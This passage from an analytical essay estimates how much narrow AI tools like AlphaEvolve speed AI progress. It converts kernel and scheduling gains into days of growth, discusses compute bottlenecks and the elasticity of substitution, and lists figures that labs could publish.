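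The labour saving has a similar problem, because it and the 1 per cent gain cannot both count in full. Google also said the search took days instead of months of engineering. If engineers would have spent those months and found an equally good rule, AlphaEvolve saved their time and delivered the 1 per cent gain sooner, but did not add a permanent 1 per cent. If they would never have tried, it added the 1 per cent but saved no time. The actual case may fall between these two.

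Counting a faster kernel as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, as Cunningham and colleagues do, works only if the modeller also counts kernel speedups in past algorithmic progress. Estimates of that progress usually measure training compute in arithmetic operations. A faster kernel may do the same operations in less time, so the speedup wouldn't appear in those estimates.

### How many days of progress a gain is worth

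A percentage is hard to judge without knowing how fast the quantity was growing already. If training needs a fraction *s* less time, and algorithmic efficiency normally grows by a factor *g* each year, the gain equals

365 × ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln *g* days of ordinary progress.

If efficiency triples every year, the 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time equals about 3.3 days of efficiency growth (365 × 0.01005 / 1.0986). If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the same cut equals 1.6 days. Google rounded the 1 per cent figure, so the 3.3-day estimate could be as low as 1.7 days or as high as 5.

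Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would mean a ninefold gain each year instead of a threefold one. Getting the extra factor of three from savings of 1 per cent would take about 109 of them a year (0.99¹⁰⁹ ≈ 1/3), on top of everything researchers already find. One such saving a month would make progress about 11 per cent faster. If progress were already tenfold a year, doubling its pace would take 229 savings a year.

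Training compute has also grown four- to fivefold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year and compute grows 4.5-fold, AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent gain is worth only 1.4 days of their combined growth. The optimiser Muon cut training time in the nanoGPT speedrun by 21 per cent. The same cut for a company's largest models would be worth 78 days of algorithmic progress alone.

The same formula works for compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, adding 0.7 per cent to a fleet equals about 2.1 days of growth (365 × ln 1.007 / ln 3.3). This may be the wrong rate for the machines whose capacity AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovered, since they include many ordinary processors. If that fleet grows only 1.5-fold a year, the gain equals 6.3 days of growth.

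These conversions show the size of a gain but don't prove that AI arrived any sooner. The 3.3 days can't simply be added to the 2.1, because one measures algorithmic progress and the other measures the growth of a fleet that does much besides training AI. A company might use the recovered machines to serve more customers, and they would then help research only through revenue.

A larger objection is that measuring gains in days of past progress may undervalue a tool whose next version will be much better. That is a reason to forecast the next version's gains explicitly, using evidence about how fast the tool is improving, but not to count the present gain as larger.

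### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

The value of freeing a machine or saving an hour of work depends on what researchers lack. Many people expect AI to supply enormous amounts of research labour, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If more careful thought can't replace compute, extra labour soon stops helping.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits the total. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay.

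Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on how they measured research compute. When they used its raw amount, σ came out at 2.58, because companies had shifted heavily towards compute as its price fell. This suggests that labour can replace compute. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at nearly full size needed far more compute than before. When they instead counted how many of these experiments a company could run, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is not statistically different from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

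If AI can do all of a researcher's work, Whitfill and Wu find that an explosion driven by software alone is plausible when σ is above 1. When σ is below 1, such an explosion would require ideas to become so much easier to find that a constant human workforce could cause one without AI, which they consider implausible.

Their data are too limited to choose between the two. They had 27 observations, one per company per year, and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction matters less than whether it stayed constant. If it changed much, the estimate based on near-full-size experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of those experiments in advance.

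The research organisation Forethought has published two replies to the bottleneck argument. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that inputs limit one another in many other parts of the economy and that AI research may well be similar. Epoch AI also says it knows of no good estimate for AI research itself. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that fixed compute and long training runs would slow progress, but argues that both have plausible workarounds. For example, better algorithms can reduce the compute that experiments need.

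Narrow tools matter to this reply because faster kernels and better schedulers let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to estimate the benefit. If a company spends its money sensibly, research effort responds to each input in proportion to that input's share of research spending. Suppose experimental compute takes 60 per cent of the budget and staff take 40. Then 0.7 per cent more experimental compute adds 0.42 per cent to research effort, while 0.7 per cent more staff time adds 0.28 per cent. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, the extra compute adds nearly the full 0.7 per cent and the extra staff time adds almost nothing. Narrow tools that save compute would then be worth more than those that save labour, and perhaps more than AI agents that write code.

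However, a faster kernel relieves the bottleneck only if the company limits the size of its largest model. In Whitfill and Wu's version with near-full-size experiments, better algorithms leave the number of experiments unchanged, because they improve the largest training runs by the same proportion. If a company uses a 1 per cent saving to scale up its largest training run by 1 per cent, its experiments have to grow too, so it can't run more of them.

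Researchers also disagree about how large an experiment has to be. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats this as a crux of the debate, because an algorithm that shows its value only in a huge training run is expensive to discover. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further achieves nothing until the company gets more compute. They cite evidence that past algorithms have indeed helped large models more than small ones. They add that researchers may have looked for such algorithms precisely because compute was growing, and might find different ones if it stopped.

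This problem affects new training methods more than kernels. Google measured its kernel's saving on Gemini itself, so it didn't have to extrapolate from a small experiment.

### Counting only what a tool adds

A modeller should subtract any gains that engineers would have found anyway. Ordinary design software found the same saving in a TPU circuit that AlphaEvolve did, so by this measure AlphaEvolve contributed nothing to the finished chip. If engineers would have matched a kernel improvement six months later, the model should count it for only six months.

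Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model shows that adding the agent's discoveries to people's can overstate the total. In the earlier example, the agent alone finds 25 of every 100 possible improvements with 0.2 units of money, and people alone find 39 with 0.5 units. Together they find 55, not 64, because some of their discoveries overlap. A takeoff model that already includes the human work should credit the agent with about 15.

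Nobody can observe what engineers would have done without the tool in any single case, but a company could measure the average difference it makes. It could randomly assign similar programs to engineers with and without the tool, then compare the results after a fixed time. Until it does, a model should use a range from only the saved labour to the full gain.

A forecast will also predict too much progress if it extends the historical trend and then adds a bonus for tools whose gains are already in that trend. Engineers have used software to design computers since the 1950s and machine learning to design chips for several years, so the past fall in the price of compute already includes much of the help from both. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule had been in use for more than a year by May 2025.

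If ideas are getting harder to find, better tools may be part of what has kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Extending the trend hides this contribution but already includes it, so the tools should raise the forecast only if they are likely to contribute more in future than they did during the years the trend covers. A modeller who believes they will should build the forecast from the separate inputs instead of extending the trend and adding to it.

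A model should also treat one-time gains differently from repeated ones. A single 1 per cent saving puts a company 3.3 days ahead on the threefold trend, and that lead doesn't grow, but twelve such savings every year increase the rate of progress.

For the next year or two, forecasters can reasonably treat a steady supply of one-time gains as a higher rate of progress. Over longer periods, that supply depends on new AI models, and so partly on chips and researchers that the takeoff model already includes. A longer-term forecast should therefore make the gains from narrow tools depend on those inputs instead of adding them independently.

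Finally, the model has to allow for delay. A kernel can help the next training run, but a chip takes three years or more to go from idea to mass production. A design that does 10 per cent more work for the same money is worth about 29 days of growth in a fleet that grows 3.3-fold a year, but the gain doesn't begin until the chips are delivered. In Davidson's median simulation, AI goes from automating a fifth of cognitive work to all of it in about three years. A chip project started at the beginning of that period would barely finish before the end.

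Models of a fast takeoff should still give chip tools some weight, because chips that companies are designing now would arrive in the middle of a takeoff that began next year. Once production starts, new chips also spread quickly, since chips less than a year old make up about 70 per cent of a fleet growing at that rate. Davidson and colleagues add that AI might shorten the delays. Davidson's earlier model includes a delay between chip research and production but omits the delays in deploying AI, so a modeller who adds narrow tools to it would also have to add the time needed to test and install them.

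### Figures that laboratories could publish

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether AI progress accelerates, more than knowing all his other inputs combined. Progress accelerates in 85 per cent of the fifth of his simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. AI companies could narrow the range by publishing the training compute of each model since 2024, which outsiders now have to guess.

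Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments, data and running AI agents. There are no public figures for spending on running agents. One estimate is that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took only 10 per cent. That shows how much there is to gain from making experiments cheaper, but not what share of all research spending goes to them.

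The most direct test of the compute bottleneck would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper options. AI agents could supply the extra labour or, cheaper still, companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the staff alone would help very little, compute is probably the bottleneck. Managers may guess badly, but they know more about this than outsiders do.

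Each time a company installs an improvement found by a narrow tool, it could publish a short entry with the date, the quantity that improved, the version it replaced, and the compute and human time the search used. The entry would also record whether the saving went to research, a larger model or customers, and whether engineers later found the same improvement by other means. A year of entries would show whether the company finds three 1 per cent gains a year or 50, and whether the number is rising, without revealing how the improvements work.
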